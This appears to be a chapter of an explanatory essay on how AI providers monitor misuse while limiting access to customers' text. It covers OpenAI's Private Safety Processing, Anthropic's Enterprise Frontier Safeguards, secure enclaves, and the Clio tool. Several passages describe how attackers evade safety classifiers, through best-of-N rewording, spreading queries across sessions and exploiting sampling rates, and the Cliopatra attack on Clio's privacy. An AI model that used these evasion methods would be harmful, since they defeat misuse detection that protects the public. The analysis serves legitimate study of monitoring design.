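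American law would probably treat a scan that Apple chose to run as a private search, whether it ran on the phone or on Apple's servers. If a law compelled the scan, the government would be searching people's phones, and in *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search even the phone of someone they have arrested. The third-party doctrine also does not apply to data that never leaves the phone, since its owner has not given it to a company. Chats with a model in the cloud do leave the phone, so storing the chat history on the phone would protect that history but leave open whether the doctrine applies to each message sent.

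Storing data on a phone does little to protect its owner from someone she lives with. Abelson and colleagues mention a woman who is planning to escape a controlling partner, and note that such partners often install spying software on the family's phones. If a classifier on Marta's phone recorded "may be leaving home", it would leave that record where her husband could find it. Her data may be safer on a company's server, behind a password he doesn't know, than on her own phone.

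## Monitoring the provider cannot read: Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A safety check that runs on a phone cannot compare the phone's owner with other users, so a provider that wants to find coordinated fraud has to make the comparison itself. It can still try to prevent its staff from reading the data. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system for this in August and September 2026, Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. With either system, business customers can hold the text, the keys to it, or both while the provider's software looks for misuse.

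### Checks that forget

The simplest way to avoid an archive is ephemeral analysis, in which a classifier scores each request while the provider processes it and the provider then discards the text. OpenAI already checked requests from its zero-retention customers this way. It works for a blunt request for ransomware, but not against someone who rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through, because the classifier has no record of the earlier attempts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists this kind of repeated attempt, called "best-of-N" jailbreaking, among Anthropic's reasons for storing data. If each rewording had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

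A provider could catch that attacker without keeping any of the text, by counting how many requests from an account the classifier blocks. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a harder example, quoted by Axios. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A classifier might well allow both questions, leaving the count at zero. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

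A monitor could store labels, which reveal more than a count and much less than a transcript. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft for a different danger, emotional dependence on chatbots. The classifiers read only the chatbot's replies and label eight behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or presenting itself as better than human company. One label means little, but many over several weeks might show a worrying pattern. A lightweight program screens every reply and passes suspicious ones to a language model to check. On replies that a person had also labelled, 86% of the combined system's labels were correct, and it found 76% of the real cases.

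Those are decent figures for a system that would need to keep only eight yes-or-no answers per reply. But one person did all the human labelling, and the replies came from conversations researchers had set up to provoke the behaviours. In conversations from earlier research, the labels clustered in neighbouring replies far more than chance would explain. This supports adding them up, although mistakes can cluster too, for example when a novelist discusses the same crime in every chat. Once the text is gone, nobody can check whether a label was right. OpenAI and Anthropic chose instead to keep the text and change who holds it.

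### A request under Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing to API customers on 22 September and has published a technical white paper on it. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consulting firm's summary of OpenAI's guide for developers, describes the process. A classifier checks each exchange as before. If it refers the exchange for further review, or if a sampling rule picks it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer is not allowed to set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy. If the customer also uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.

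Automated systems then look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives a safety signal that contains only a category and a severity. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account.

"Zero retention" is therefore a slightly misleading name for an arrangement that creates a new 30-day record. The customer's key also protects less than it seems to, because it stops a curious employee or a thief who copies the storage, but the customer has to let the review software use it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that hiding text from a company's employees does not hide it from the company's systems, since software has to unlock the text to scan it.

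A classifier that judges one exchange at a time will not refer a harmless-looking one, so what the system can find depends largely on the sampling rule. If the rule picked one exchange in ten, an attacker who needed only five innocent-looking answers would have about an 8% chance of leaving at least two of them in the records. A fraud that used a thousand requests would leave about a hundred. Sampling therefore suits large operations and mostly misses a patient person with a short list of questions. It also keeps most innocent traffic out of the records, unlike Anthropic's 30-day rule.

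Images that may show child sexual abuse are still an exception, and OpenAI keeps them for its staff to examine whatever the customer's settings.

### The version on OpenAI's own servers

In August OpenAI also described an option in which it would store the text itself, under keys that only the customer controlled. OpenAI's developer guide describes Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off". OpenAI can impose it on a customer with zero data retention for particular models, after written notice. It then keeps encrypted logs on its own servers and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law".

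OpenAI's rule that staff will not read the logs unless the law requires it implies that they could. If only the customer had the key, staff could not read the logs even if the law required it. So a customer who cares about court orders should ask who holds the keys rather than rely on the word "encrypted".

### A request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system has three parts that customers can choose separately: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review. If a customer left out automated review, Anthropic's reviewers would presumably still open some of its flagged conversations.

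The software analyses a rolling window of traffic, dropping the oldest day as a new one comes in. It looks for attempts to develop hacking or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. Flags go to the customer's staff, who decide what to do.

It is less clear where the analysis takes place. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that the monitoring is "done via automated systems we provide to you", while Wells Fargo, a bank that Anthropic consulted, wrote that it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic "operates the detection". Anthropic also warns customers that their cloud company will bill them for "data egress", which means moving data out of a cloud. This suggests that Anthropic's machines read at least some of the logs outside the customer's account.

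The system reached public beta in November, but access is not automatic. On its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, Anthropic asks organisations to apply so that it can check their eligibility, and applying does not guarantee access.

| | Private Safety Processing | Private Retention, on OpenAI's servers | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that is kept | Exchanges a classifier refers, plus a sample | Flagged exchanges, plus a sample | A rolling window of traffic |
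| Where it is | The customer's cloud storage | OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud storage, if the customer chooses |
| What the provider's staff learn from a flag | Category and severity | Category and severity | Anthropic has not said in its announcement |
| When staff can see content | Possible child abuse images, or if the customer shares it | Possible child abuse images, or if the law requires it | Never required, if the customer chooses automated review |

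Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's login to write malware, the bank should be the first to know. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, because the flag warns him that he has been detected. Anthropic reduces this risk by vetting customers, and classifiers still check his requests as they arrive. OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer better, because the company learns the category and severity of the flag and can cut him off without reading anything. Gogia describes the arrangement as the customer holding the case and the vendor holding the alert.

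### Sealed hardware

Both systems mainly protect the text after the model has answered. While the model is working, an ordinary server holds the text unencrypted in its memory, where an administrator with enough access could copy it. A secure enclave, a sealed area inside a processor, is meant to prevent this. The chip encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory, so the machine's other programs, operating system and administrators see only scrambled data.

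Remote attestation gives the user evidence that the machine at the other end has such an enclave and is running the right program. As the program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a published one. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only that enclave can open it. If a rogue employee had added a line that copied the text elsewhere, the fingerprint would not match and the device would not send the request.

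Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on this principle. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for outsiders to inspect, and an iPhone will not send a request to a server running anything else. Meta uses a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, so that Meta cannot read the messages those features process.

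OpenAI is testing its own version, Private Inference, which it introduced on 29 September. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that a small group of business customers began trialling it on 25 November. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), Private Inference is still in alpha and has no public price.

Processing conversations in a secure enclave protects users much more than a promise about staff access, but less than end-to-end encryption, as the LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues. Users still have to trust the chip maker, the network operators and whatever system monitors for abuse. An enclave guarantees that a particular program is running, but not that the program is good for the user. If the approved program contains a classifier that sends out "self-harm, severe" whenever it sees certain words, the enclave will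 reliably run that classifier.

A monitor that compares conversations could also run inside an enclave. It would decrypt the records there, compare them, send out a category and a severity, and discard the rest. Outsiders could check what the software does with the text, which would answer the complaint that the provider's own software has to decrypt it somewhere.

### Patterns without people

Clio, the tool Anthropic used to find the spam network in 2024, leaves the archive where it is and instead protects people by restricting what comes out of it. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and another program groups similar summaries. Claude then describes each group, the tool drops groups that are too small, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.

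Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. Anthropic also had a model check each stage of Clio's process for private details, and it found fewer as the process went on and almost none by the end. These results are good, but they cover only ordinary conversations, and nobody in the test was trying to defeat Clio.

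In 2026 the privacy researchers Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz published an attack called Cliopatra. The attacker writes chats so that they land in the same group as the target's chat. The group then passes the minimum size even though it contains only one real person, and its description can give away what she wrote. In tests on invented medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographic details and one symptom could extract her medical history in 39% of cases. The attacker needs to see Clio's output, which is mostly available only to Anthropic's staff, so the danger to any one user today is small. But the attack shows that a minimum group size is a weak guarantee when anyone can open accounts. Adding carefully measured random noise to the results can mathematically limit what leaks, but it makes them somewhat less accurate.

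### Who receives the warrant

All of these systems leave a readable archive somewhere, except the enclaves that keep nothing after answering. The systems that keep an archive differ in who can be forced to hand it over.

A detective who wants text kept in a bank's own storage must normally go to the bank or to the cloud company that runs the storage. If the bank holds the key, the cloud company may have only encrypted text. The bank therefore usually learns about the demand and can fight it, which a ChatGPT user often cannot do. The third-party doctrine also has less force against records that a business keeps for itself under its own key, because the business has not really handed them over.

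The detective can still ask the provider for what it holds. OpenAI would have the index and the safety signals, and could presumably use them to list every customer that had set off a biology alert. The signals do not reveal what anyone wrote, but the police would learn from them whose storage to ask for next.

Lawsuits are harder to predict. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had said whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. In American federal courts, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a lawyer could argue that OpenAI controls any record its software can open. OpenAI could reply that it has no right to take the text for other purposes. The 2025 order to keep deleted chats exempted customers with zero data retention, but a judge who learned that OpenAI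 keeps an index of 30-day records might be less willing to grant that exemption.

### Widening the search

Apple's critics worried that a government could add pictures to the hidden list on every iPhone. A classifier is easier to widen, because the provider can make it look for something new by changing a sentence in its written policy. As of August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its exact criteria for a cyberattack or for unsafe use.

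Customers of these systems receive the alerts, which gives them a safeguard that iPhone owners would not have had. A newspaper that began to get alerts about its reporters' contacts with whistleblowers would know that the categories had changed. This safeguard works only for categories that the provider tells the customer about. A government that wanted a secret category would demand that the alerts for it go only to the provider.

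Attestation could close some of that gap. If the chip's fingerprint covered the classifier and its policy, a customer's computer could detect any change before sending more text. But providers update classifiers often, partly because attackers keep finding ways around them, so a customer would see a new fingerprint every few weeks without knowing what had changed. The provider could publish each version, but attackers would study it, as programmers did with Apple's NeuralHash. The likeliest compromise is that outside auditors would examine each version privately and confirm its fingerprint, which is close to what Apple offered for its list. In the summary of a conference talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on this technology, lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved challenges (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

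### When the flag is wrong

Suppose a virologist at a drug company triggers a high-severity biology alert. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity. They cannot see that the questions concern a vaccine, so if they act on the alert alone, they may cut off a company that is doing what its licence allows. The company can check its own records, work out what happened, and send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

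A customer who appeals may thus have to give up some of the design's privacy, since the quickest way to prove innocence is to show what the system was built to hide. OpenAI lets the customer decide whether to do so, which is better than deciding for them. But the customer also has to do the investigating. Gogia says that zero data retention has moved the forensic burden without removing it. A large bank already has people for this, while a design firm with five employees may have nobody who can interpret an alert about its own software. The firm also has only 30 days before the record expires, unless someone makes a copy.

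Hiding the text from the provider's reviewers also prevents them from filtering out most of a classifier's false alarms. Under both systems, the customer's staff read the text instead, and they probably make better decisions because they know their own virologists.

### Whether it works

Neither company's announcement gave a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Gogia thinks the technique is sound, since security teams have relied on derived signals for a generation, and that the hard part is verifying the results. As of August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

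Customers can do some of the testing themselves. A bank could pay a team to spread a known attack over ten sessions and several staff accounts, then count the alerts. It could also count the false alarms from a month of its analysts' ordinary work. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays a Bloomberg report that the early customers include Microsoft and Databricks, which have the skills to run such tests well. If several customers published their results, outsiders would know more about these systems than they do about ChatGPT's safety summaries.

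Such a test would miss one important weakness. If each customer's records are stored separately under a separate key, it may be hard for the software to compare customers. The twelve accounts used to seek pensioners' bank passwords were registered to twelve different people. A provider could still notice that they had opened on the same afternoon and compare their safety signals, but it would need access to all twelve stores to see that the prompts used the same wording. A fraudster who holds his own key can also withdraw it. For now, vetting keeps most fraudsters out of these programmes, so the difficulty of comparing customers matters less than it would if everyone could join.

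### Marta at work and at home

Neither system is open to private users, so most people's chats are still on the provider's servers, where reviewers can read some of them.

If Marta used a chatbot through her employer's account, one of these systems could cover her, but the log would be in her employer's storage, under her employer's key. The software might only be looking for hackers, but her manager's security team could open the same 30 days of logs and find her questions about custody and the letter asking for a transfer without giving a reason. Both systems protect the employer from the provider, but nothing in their design would stop a firm from using its new archive to watch its staff.

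The same protection is harder to extend to private users. A business customer has staff who can read a flagged conversation and judge it, but a private user is the only person on the customer's side, so a flag about a planned attack would go to the person planning it. The provider would have to rely on a flag that nobody had checked against the conversation, or keep a way for its own reviewers to open the text. An unchecked flag may be enough for a helpline message, since Marta could see the note and correct it. It is not enough for a report to the police, because nobody would have checked whether the program had interpreted her conversation correctly.
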